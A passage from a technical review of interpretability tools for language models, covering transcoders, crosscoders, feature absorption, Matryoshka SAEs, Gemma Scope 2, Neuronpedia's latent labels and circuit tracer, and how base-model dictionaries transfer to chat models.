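| Constant | | | −0.4 |

The first three sources make up 3.1 of the 3.4 in positive contributions, so pruning keeps them and drops the 40 others. The same step is then repeated for each of the three. The source "word begins with D" might get nearly all its input from the token "Data", which ends that branch. The finished graph has a handful of nodes and can be read as an explanation of how the model takes the D from "Data" and the A from "Authority", then joins them.

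Pruning is essential because the full graph is so large. With 100 active latents per token in each of 26 layers, a six-token prompt has 15,600 active latents. Dunefsky and colleagues prune greedily, keeping only the top contributors at each step. This can miss a cause made up of many small contributions.

A graph is best treated as a hypothesis. To test this one, a researcher could set the "word begins with D" feature to zero in the real model and check whether "DA" becomes less likely. If the error nodes are large, the graph is missing much of the computation. The graph also can't explain why the attention heads attended to "Data", because it treats the attention scores as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain those scores.

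### Skip transcoders

Part of what an MLP sublayer does is close to linear, such as rotating a vector or passing it on at a different strength. An ordinary transcoder handles this badly. If 50 latents are active on a token, its output can vary along only 50 directions, so it needs many latents to imitate even a simple linear map. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed adding a direct linear path from input to output:

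ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip takes over the linear part and leaves the latents to represent the rest.

Paulo and colleagues compared all three designs on Pythia 160M, using the same width and 32 active latents per token. A language model described each latent, then used the description to pick out the texts on which the latent was active.

| Design | Correct picks | Rise in prediction loss |
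|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP output | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.73% |

Transcoders are more interpretable than SAEs mostly because they are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing activations. The gain in accuracy comes from the skip connection. On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE, but ordinary transcoders were not tested.

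The skip connection has a drawback that these scores don't capture. W_skip is a dense matrix with no latents to label, so its computation is unexplained. Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work. The skip connection doesn't prevent circuit tracing, since a linear path is easy to follow, but a lower error no longer means that the interpretable part of the transcoder explains more.

### Features spread over several layers

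*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of using a separate dictionary for each layer. The first is duplication. A feature that one layer computes can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and every SAE along the way learns it again. In the paper's example, two features are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Per-layer SAEs need 13 latents (5 + 5 + 3) to represent these three features.

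The other weakness is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly build one feature. Each layer's dictionary then captures only part of the feature, so no single latent represents all of it.

A crosscoder deals with both by sharing latents between layers. Google trained the "weakly causal" kind, in which a latent takes its input from one layer and helps to reconstruct the residual stream at that layer and later ones. With f_l for the latents that take their input from layer l, the reconstruction at layer m is

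x̂_m = Σ W_dec(l→m) f_l + b_m, summed over all l up to m.

A latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to, so it can represent a feature whose direction changes across layers. Because a latent writes only to later layers, it can't use information from layer 31 to explain layer 12.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has the same structure, but its latents take their input from the residual stream just before an MLP sublayer and help produce the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. One CLT latent can therefore replace a chain of near-identical latents in successive single-layer transcoders, which shortens attribution graphs. A CLT can also have skip connections, each linking an MLP's input to its output.

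Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. It performed much better than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, but needed about twice the computing power to reach the same loss. They also warn that the shorter causal description a crosscoder gives probably differs from what the model does. If ten layers each adjust a feature slightly, a graph that shows this as a single arrow leaves out the ten separate steps.

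Crosscoders may also find fewer cross-layer features than they appear to. *fmxcoders* reports that standard crosscoder latents write to many layers but get their activation, on average, from only one or two. Each latent in Google's crosscoders takes its input from a single layer by design, so the criticism doesn't apply to them directly. Still, a latent's large decoder weights in several layers are weak evidence that the model represents one feature across all of them.

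### Feature absorption

Outside researchers found that the first Gemma Scope has a flaw called feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some relevant cases because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always clear.

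In one SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. It is active on most such words, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. A linear probe can still detect from the model's activation that "short" starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether latent 1085 carries the spelling information. Its direction overlaps only slightly with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. Setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, setting the latent to zero had no significant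 effect.

The sparsity penalty causes this, and it also favours merged latents such as the "blue square" one. Folding "starts with S" into the "short" latent gives the same reconstruction with one active latent instead of two. This works whenever one concept always implies another. In an artificial dataset with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the SAE learned a latent for "first feature but not second".

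Absorption is worse than ordinary feature splitting. Another Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", but a researcher can easily find both and combine them. With absorption, the main latent looks complete, but the cases it misses are scattered among latents with other labels. A latent for deceptive statements could have similar gaps, and someone using it to detect deception would not know which statements it missed.

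Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. Their deliberately strict measure counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates, so it probably underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another token.

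Switching to transcoders doesn't help, since Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in them as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy.

### The Matryoshka loss

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents are in a fixed order, and training requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

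loss = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², where x̂_m uses only the first m latents.

In a simple example, an activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, "starts with S" and "short". "Starts with S" is in the small group, "short" is only in the full dictionary, and each active latent still adds a penalty of λ.

| What is active on "short" | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|
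| Both latents | 0 + 2λ | 1 + 0 + 2λ |
| Only "short", with "starts with S" absorbed | 0 + λ | 2 + 0 + λ |

Absorption lowers the ordinary loss for any λ. It lowers the Matryoshka loss only if λ is above 1, because the small group's reconstruction can't use the "short" latent and would leave the whole activation unexplained. This protection depends on the general latent being in a smaller group than the specific one. If both are in the same group, absorption still lowers the loss by λ.

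Bussmann and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest of which had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, they compared it with BatchTopK, the same design without nesting:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, but took about 50% longer to train. The drop in absorption is large enough to be convincing for first letters, but the researchers didn't measure it for any other concepts in a full-sized language model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity, so it doesn't cure the instability described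 in the previous section.

Google DeepMind used "a version of" this loss for Gemma Scope 2. Its technical paper doesn't report an absorption rate for the new dictionaries. It shows only that earlier latents tend to be active more often in SAEs for the 1B base model, as expected if they represent more general concepts. The paper also lists as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting. The claim that Gemma Scope 2 fixes absorption therefore rests mainly on Bussmann and colleagues' results for an older model and a somewhat different SAE.

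### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

The release covers the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3. Google trained the dictionaries on the base models, then fine-tuned them for the chat models.

| Dictionary | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers | Latents | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs (three sites) and transcoders | All | Every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| SAEs (three sites) and transcoders | All | Four layers | 16K, 65K, 262K; also 1M for residual-stream SAEs | 10, 50, 150 |
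| Weakly causal crosscoders | All | Four layers jointly | 65K to 1M | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M, 1B | All layers jointly | 262K, 524K | 50, 150 |

The four layers are 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Transcoders and CLTs are available both with and without skip connections. Google DeepMind also trained some dictionaries with several random seeds, so researchers can measure how much the latents depend on the seed, which the first Gemma Scope didn't allow.

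CLTs exist only for the two smallest models, probably because of the compute they require. Each layer needs one decoder matrix for itself and one for every later layer. The 1B model's 26 layers therefore need 351 matrices, while the 27B model's 62 layers would need 1,953 larger ones. The Google DeepMind model card for the 4B chat model describes a folder of CLTs, but also states that only the 270M and 1B models have them.

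Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained over 1 trillion parameters in total. A single 262K-latent SAE for the 27B model's residual stream has about 2.8 billion parameters, more than many of the language models that researchers study with such tools.

The team recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four-layer set, with 262K latents and a medium L0, for finding latents linked to a behaviour. To trace circuits, it recommends the skip transcoders that cover every layer, perhaps with only 16K latents because large graphs take a lot of compute.

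### Changes to training

The first Gemma Scope charged a fixed λ for each active latent, so the team found out a dictionary's L0 only after training it. Gemma Scope 2 instead penalises the distance from a chosen target L*:

penalty = λ × (2/L*) × (‖f‖₀ − L*)²

With a target of 50, a token with exactly 50 active latents incurs no penalty, while one with 40 or 60 incurs a penalty of 4λ. Setting a target lets researchers train dictionaries for different layers and models at the same L0 and compare them fairly. Taken literally, the formula also penalises simple tokens for using few latents, which works against JumpReLU's advantage of varying the number of latents from token to token.

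A second penalty discourages latents from being active too often, which is a known problem with JumpReLU SAEs. A latent's frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the method for estimating gradients for the thresholds also works for this penalty. With a strong version of the penalty, Google DeepMind eliminated all latents active on over 10% of tokens. However, some real features may be that common. If the model has a feature for "this text is in English", a dictionary trained this way can't represent it with a single latent.

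Multi-layer dictionaries take a lot of compute to train from random weights, so the team built them from trained single-layer ones. Joining these directly produced many copies of the same latent. To avoid the copies, the team started at the earliest layer and selected the first latents in each dictionary's Matryoshka order. For each latent selected, it excluded the most similar latents in later layers, measuring similarity by the product of the earlier decoder direction and the later encoder weights. The team began training with a high target L0 and lowered it to its final value over 50,000 steps.

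In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting values after training. Google DeepMind takes this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a multi-layer dictionary needs. It could also mean that training settled near its starting point and missed a better solution. A comparison with a crosscoder trained from random weights would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

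### Findings on skip connections and graph sparsity

At the same L0, skip connections reduced the fraction of variance unexplained for both transcoders and CLTs. The team calls skip connections "strictly beneficial", which is true of reconstruction, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is interpretable.

The team compared attribution graphs by counting the latents needed to account for a given share of the total influence on the output. CLTs needed fewer than single-layer transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number for both. Anthropic had already found that CLTs give sparser graphs, but Google DeepMind's evidence comes from a single prompt, the one about the National Data Authority, on the 1B chat model. Sparser graphs are easier to read, but the comparison doesn't test whether they describe the model more accurately.

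Several other results in the paper also come from the 1B model alone, including the findings that latents active on many tokens are slightly less interpretable and that wider SAEs with a higher L0 reconstruct better with little effect on interpretability. The frequency measurements do cover several model sizes. The paper has little evidence about how interpretable the dictionaries for the 27B model are, although Google presents tools for that model as essential for studying behaviour that appears only at scale. Researchers who want to trace circuits in the 27B model also have to use single-layer transcoders, which produced the less sparse graphs in the 1B test. Single-layer transcoders can still be useful. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used them to find circuits in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

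## Neuronpedia and the software around the dictionaries

The Gemma Scope downloads contain weights, constants and thresholds, but no explanation of what each latent in a dictionary stands for. Researchers can look this up on Neuronpedia, a free website with a page for each latent.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 to catalogue the neurons of GPT-2. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site began as a game in which players explained neurons and a language model scored their explanations. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game to build tools for researchers. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode Research builds and operates the site and has no plans to make money from it. Its backers include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term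 Future Fund and Anthropic.

### How a feature page is made

Google's beginner demo uses an SAE for layer 20 of the Gemma 2 2B base model. It has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 71, so about 0.4% of its latents are active on an average token. Neuronpedia's page for latent 1089 in this SAE shows what the process produces:

1. Run text through the model and the SAE. Here this means 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 4.7 million tokens.
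2. Record how often the latent is active and store the passages where it is most active. Latent 1089 is active on 0.538% of tokens, or about 25,000 of them.
3. Multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's output vector for each token in the vocabulary. A high result means the latent directly makes that token more likely. The highest are "dogs" (2.25), "dog" (2.09) and "pets" (2.03).
4. Show a language model the stored passages and ask for a short label. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's label is "dogs and pets".

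The third step leaves out the five layers after layer 20, which can change the latent's effect. Some labelling methods also show the language model the promoted tokens. For example, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives the model 24 tokens around each peak activation, the peak token, and the ten tokens that the latent promotes most.

### One latent, from activations to steering

In *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, Wu (2024) runs the same SAE on the question "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?" The model splits the question into 13 tokens and puts a start marker in front. Each of those 13 tokens has between 47 and 93 latents with a value above 1, and the average is 72, very close to the SAE's L0.

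The number is 7,017 on the start marker. The SAE probably handles start markers so badly because Google left them out of the training data. Anyone averaging latents over a whole prompt should drop this token first.

Latent 10004 is the most active latent on "using", "a" and the first half of "wormhole". Wu identifies it with time travel. This label can fit even on "using" and "a" because, by layer 20, attention can have brought over information from "travel through time". The labeller therefore needs to see the surrounding text as well as the peak tokens.

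To test the latent, Wu added 100 times its decoder direction to the residual stream of the 2B chat model and asked the model whether people find poodles or doodles cuter. Most of the answer was ordinary, but it gave the origin of doodles as "Space-travel, time-travel or a blend". The latent seems to have had the expected effect, although this is one sampled answer and Wu didn't compare it with steering along a random direction.

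Wu also copied the latent's value from a text about space and time travel into the dog question. The ten tokens that gained most included "teleport", "transporter", "multiverse" and "PhysRevD" (the abbreviation of a physics journal), but none was about time. "Time travel" may be too narrow a label, or at least a poor description of what the latent does to the output.

In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) describe another way to steer. They raise the latent's value and replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction. Unlike Wu's first method, this adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the change being tested.

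### How labels mislead

Labels come from the passages where a latent is most active, so they give little information about its weaker activations. Latent 1089 is active on about one token in 186, and it's hard to believe that the Pile discusses dogs that often, so many of the weaker activations probably have another cause. One possible cause is a preceding "your", since Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the latent 'after "your" or related to "dogs"'. A hundred stored passages would cover less than half a percent of the tokens on which the latent is active if each contained one such token. Treating every activation as a sign that a text is about dogs would probably produce many false positives.

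Other latents in the same SAE have labels that don't even agree with each other:

| Latent | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 468 | "terms related to scientific and technical processes" | "followed by a closing parenthesis" | "words followed by punctuation" |
| 12494 | "specific references to historical figures or events" | "Code, database, or technical terms" | "roles and treatment contexts" |
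| 4096 | "nothing, as it did not activate for any content" | "Code, parentheses, or special characters" | "code and technical jargon" |

For latent 468, Neuronpedia lists a closing parenthesis as the most promoted token, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's label is probably right. GPT-4o-mini's label seems to describe the kind of text where parentheses are common. It could fit every stored passage and still fail on new ones, since most technical words don't come before a parenthesis.

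None of the three labels for latent 12494 looks right. According to Neuronpedia, the latent makes opening quotation marks less likely and promotes words such as "The", "This" and "What", so it may be active just after a quotation opens, though this is a guess. Latent 4096 is odder because two models gave it a meaning, while Neuronpedia's other labeller detected no activity. These are hand-picked cases, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

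### Scoring the labels

One way to catch bad labels is to test how well they predict activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) has a language model use each label to pick out passages that activate the latent, as in the transcoder comparison in the previous section. The score depends on which passages are used. If the active ones are all among the latent's strongest activations, "dogs" could get a perfect score for latent 1089 even if most of its weaker activations have nothing to do with dogs. Drawing passages from the whole range of activations makes the test harder and fairer.

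In the published 2025 version, Paulo and colleagues also score labels by the effects of intervening on the latent. This scoring method explains some latents the other methods miss, presumably including ones whose effect on the output is clearer than the text that activates them.

Measured error rates for labels are scarce. In the transcoder comparison, labels led to the wrong pick about 30% of the time for SAE latents and 21% for transcoder latents. Neuronpedia's Gemma labels don't appear to have a comparable figure, and the labels for latents 468 and 12494 have no scores.

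Cost is one likely reason. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama 3.1 rate, interpreting the 64 million Gemma Scope 2 latents on Neuronpedia would cost about $55,000. EleutherAI also found that language models' explanations were similar to people's, so hiring human labellers would not help much if they saw the same unrepresentative passages.

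In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new labels for many Gemma Scope latents, but these covered only five of the 2B model's 26 layers.

### Search, steering and data

Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million latents by entering either a description such as "deception", which returns latents with similar labels, or a text, which returns the latents most active on it. Searching by description is quicker, but it can't find a mislabeled latent. Searching by text doesn't rely on labels, so it is safer for checking whether a dictionary covers a concept. However, it requires good example texts, and a latent that is active on one of them may be responding to something other than the concept.

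Users can also steer a model in the browser and choose how strongly to steer it. Programs can do all of this through an API, which Neuronpedia has offered since March 2024. The labels and stored activations are free to download. When Lin made the site's code public in March 2025, the data came to over 4 terabytes and included more than 50 million explanations. Researchers can run their own copy of the site, for example to study a dictionary they don't want to publish yet.

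### The public circuit tracer

Neuronpedia also draws attribution graphs, which the previous section described. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the underlying library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme, and the website version to Decode Research. The first Gemma graphs used the transcoders from Gemma Scope. Google had released these as a small extra for the 2B model, but they turned out to be what outsiders needed to try Anthropic's method on a Google model.

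Users can test a graph by steering the latents in it. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) gives the example "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Suppressing the "capital" latents changed the answer to "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" latents changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California latent produced "Sacramento".

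Lin calls the two suppression results "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit, though not proof. That seems fair for this prompt, because the model still performed the step that Lin hadn't suppressed. But the graph doesn't show why the answer was Albany rather than some other capital, and a demonstration on one simple fact is weak evidence about longer reasoning. At the time, the site accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens.

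Neuronpedia later added two scores for how much a graph leaves out. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes through latents instead of error nodes, and the completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph explains. In a preprint by Giuseppe Birardi that Neuronpedia features, compact graphs for questions about US capitals had a replacement score of about 0.54 and a completeness score of about 0.83. The replacement score means that nearly half the influence went through error nodes or through latents that the graphs omitted.

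### Why so many researchers use Gemma

Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2B model, which is small enough for researchers to repeat an experiment many times on one modest processor. The model's 2.6 billion parameters take up about 5 gigabytes at two bytes each. Llama 3.1 8B, a popular open model from Meta, needs about 16 gigabytes.

Loading a dictionary is also easy. Decode Research's *SAELens* is a free library for training and analysing SAEs, and the example in its quick-start guide loads one from Gemma Scope. The user only has to name the release, the SAE and the device to run it on. The library's main developer is David Chanin, who led the work on feature absorption. Newcomers often meet Gemma Scope in teaching material. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, uses it in its exercises on SAEs, and Google provides notebooks and the demo on Neuronpedia.

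Of the 40 models on Neuronpedia's home page in October 2026, 18 were versions of Gemma, 12 of Qwen and 3 of Llama. This overstates Gemma's popularity, since ten of the 18 are the Gemma 3 models that Google covered in Gemma Scope 2. The choices of outside researchers are better evidence:

- Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) describes a benchmark that compares seven SAE designs on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M.
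- *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering, takes concepts from lists of Gemma Scope labels and tests methods on the 2B and 9B chat models.
- Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b* lists three further sets of dictionaries that outsiders released for this model in April, August and October 2025, all after Gemma 3 had come out.

None of this measures how many researchers use Gemma Scope, and there appears to be no survey that does. If its popularity leads researchers to develop most methods on Gemma 2 2B, they may not notice that some of those methods depend on that model's quirks. Label errors can also affect benchmarks, because a benchmark that takes its concepts from the labels will penalise a latent whose label is wrong.

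### Dictionaries for Llama and Qwen

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), the closest early rival, came out in October 2024. Its 256 SAEs cover every layer and sublayer of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, with 32K and 128K latents. It matches Gemma Scope's coverage of layers, but has only one model size and no SAEs as wide as Google's largest. Layer coverage alone therefore doesn't explain why Gemma became the usual choice. Gemma's smaller model and Gemma Scope's earlier release and demo probably all helped.

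Dictionaries for larger or newer models tend to cover fewer layers. Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, as hosted on Neuronpedia, covers layer 50. Andy Arditi's SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B cover seven layers of each model. This coverage is enough for steering but not for tracing circuits.

Qwen's interpretability tools have been catching up with Gemma's. Alibaba has released Qwen Scope, Chanin and Adam Karvonen have trained SAEs for several Qwen versions, and the circuit tracer has supported Qwen3 4B since August 2025. Unlike Gemma 2, Qwen3 4B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the written reasoning with the tracer's graph.

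### The situation in 2026

In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced pages for Gemma Scope 2 and circuit tracing for Gemma 3. The tracing library now works with any model in the widely used Transformers format once someone writes a short mapping for it. Users still need transcoders for the model, so Gemma 3, which already has them, has an advantage that better software can't remove.

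Gemma 4 has much less support than Gemma 3. Chanin's SAE for the 31B model covers the residual stream at layer 30 and uses the Matryoshka design with 131K latents. Neuronpedia shows the SAE's latents but can't yet run new text through the SAE, so users can't search by text. Researchers tracing circuits in a Gemma model are better off with Gemma 3.

Neuronpedia itself has become less dependent on SAEs. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site's blog, announced a series of other tools during 2026, which Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes briefly:

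| Tool | Announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis | January | Detects when a chat model drifts from its usual character and limits the drift |
| Natural Language Autoencoders | May | Translate activations into plain English |
| HeadVis | June | Shows what over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models do |
| Jacobian Lens | July | Shows the concepts a model "holds in mind" at each token |

Natural Language Autoencoders are the most direct alternative to a labelled dictionary because they describe an activation without first splitting it into latents. Neuronpedia offers one for Gemma 3 27B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. They remove the need to label millions of latents from a few passages each, but a fluent description can be wrong in the same way as a label and needs the same kind of testing on new text.

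## Using dictionaries trained on base models to study chat models

Most of the Gemma 2 SAEs were trained on base models, but most safety questions, including those about refusals and jailbreaks, concern chat models. Only six of the 431 SAEs counted earlier were trained on a chat model (two widths at each of three layers of the 9B version). Anyone who studies refusals in the 2B chat model, or follows a computation through every layer of the 9B chat model, has to use SAEs trained on the corresponding base model.

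An SAE trained on a base model works on the chat model only if chat training leaves the model's directions mostly unchanged. If chat training creates a new direction, such as one for "this request calls for a refusal", the SAE has no latent for it. The SAE then either leaves that part of the activation out of its reconstruction or spreads it over latents that represent other things.

### Early tests on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

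There was some reason for optimism before Gemma Scope. In 2024, researchers trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of several models and then swapped them. The most detailed results are for the middle layer of Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. These are the results on its chat version:

| Text | SAE | L0 | Rise in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
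| The Pile | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69% |
| The Pile | Base | 126 | 0.10 | 61% |
| The model's own responses | Chat | 168 | 0.30 | 54% |
| The model's own responses | Base | 190 | 0.33 | 50% |

The base SAE raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAE did, though it used more latents and explained less of the variance. Both SAEs did worse on the model's own responses, probably because they were trained on the Pile and not on conversations. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

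The swapped SAEs failed on a few tokens with unusually large activations, mainly start markers and line breaks. These tokens made up less than 1% of the total, and the figures above exclude them. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model largely fixed the problem. Training an SAE from scratch took 800 million tokens.

The other, more relevant exception is the first-generation Gemma 2B. SAEs trained on the base model did not transfer to its chat version, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training. Transfer therefore depends on the model, so Google had to test it again for Gemma 2.

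### The Gemma Scope test

Google DeepMind ran that test on the 9B model. It had the chat model write 1,024 responses to prompts sampled from the data used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It then replaced the residual-stream activations on those responses with reconstructions, once from the base SAEs and once from the chat SAEs.

The base SAEs raised the prediction loss almost as little as the chat SAEs did. The gap was wider for the fraction of variance unexplained. The base SAEs' reconstructions were reasonable but clearly further from the real activations than the chat SAEs' reconstructions were.

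The team's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" features the base model already has, making some more active and others less. It also adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. A base SAE can represent the re-weighted features but misses the new ones.

Missing a new concept could leave a noticeable share of the variance unexplained but barely raise the loss. Suppose the chat model's activation for a token is (3, 1, 1), where the third number represents the new concept, and the average activation is zero. A base SAE that misses only this concept returns (3, 1, 0). The squared error is 1 out of a total of 11, so about 9% of the variance is unexplained. If the concept raises the probability of the correct next token from 0.49 to 0.50, losing it adds only 0.02 to the loss.

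A base SAE could score well on delta loss and still miss something essential to refusals, because delta loss is an average over all the tokens in a response, while a refusal may depend on one or two of them. Suppose the chat model gives a probability of 0.9 to the first token of a 200-token refusal, and the SAE's reconstruction cuts this to 0.09. The loss on that token rises by 2.3, but the average over the response rises by only about 0.01.

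The chat SAEs were also a weak standard of comparison, because Google DeepMind trained them on the same pre-training documents as the base SAEs rather than on conversations. It put the marker that opens a user's turn at the start of each document and the marker that opens the model's turn at the end. Training skipped the opening marker, whose activations are much larger than the rest. The test therefore doesn't measure how much better a dictionary trained on real conversations would do.

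Delta loss is even less informative on user prompts, where someone looking for jailbreaks might want to use an SAE. Splicing in a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss on these prompts. The team explains that chat models are trained to give good responses, not to predict what users will write. A change in loss on user tokens is therefore weak evidence of whether the SAE has kept the information that matters.

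### Looking for latents that only the chat model has

A more direct approach is to search for the new features themselves. A crosscoder can do this if it spans two models instead of several layers. Each latent then has a single activation value but two decoder directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base direction has shrunk to almost nothing, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders, measured this with

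½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) ÷ the larger of the two).

A latent with lengths of 1 and 0.05 scores 0.975. Equal lengths give 0.5, and a score above 0.9 counts as "chat-only".

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) applied this method to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The paper's first crosscoder, with 73,728 latents at the middle layer, had 3,176 chat-only latents. Most were artefacts of the L1 penalty, which grows with the combined length of each active latent's two directions.

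One artefact is complete shrinkage. When a latent's value is 1, a penalty of λ per unit of length shortens each of its directions by λ/2, much as the L1 penalty causes shrinkage in ordinary SAEs. If λ is 0.3 and a concept's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the crosscoder shortens the first to 0.85 and the second to zero. The concept then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also has it in a weaker form.

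The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only one. The L1 penalty doesn't favor the shared latent over the split, because a shared latent with a length of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and so do two latents with a length of 1 in one model each. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly identical directions.

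To detect both problems, they calculated how much each chat-only latent's direction had to be scaled to best fit the base model's activations, and did the same for the chat model's. Suppose the latent is active on 100 tokens. In the chat model the concept is present on all of them with strength 2, so the best scale is 2. In the base model it is present on only 60 of them with the same strength, so the best scale is 1.2. The base-to-chat ratio is 0.6, which suggests that the base model has much of the concept too. A truly chat-specific latent would have a ratio near zero.

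They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents are active on average and doesn't penalise length. Under this rule, splitting a shared concept uses up two places instead of one. The table gives the number of apparently new latents for five pairs of models, with the share that failed the check (a ratio above 0.6) in brackets:

| Fine-tuned model | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
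|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 (67%) | 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 (50%) | 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 (58%) | 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, tuned further on medicine | 246 (96%) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, trained further on reasoning | 59 (98%) | 0 |

The Gemma result fits the re-weighting hypothesis well. Only 134 of the 73,728 latents were chat-only, while over 62,000 had directions of similar length in both models. But the number of new latents depends on the cut-off. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 301 latents had ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 had ratios below 0.6. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from one the base model already had but used in different contexts.

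### What the chat-specific latents do

These few latents account for much of the difference in the chat model's behavior. Minder and colleagues tested this with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contribution of selected latents, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. On the first few tokens of a response, adding the top half of the latents closed 50% of the gap between the two models, compared with 6% for the bottom half.

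The gap was more than three times as large on those early tokens as over whole responses. Much of it also came from the chat markers, the special tokens that show where each turn begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these markers. Using the chat model's activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as adding the top half of the latents.

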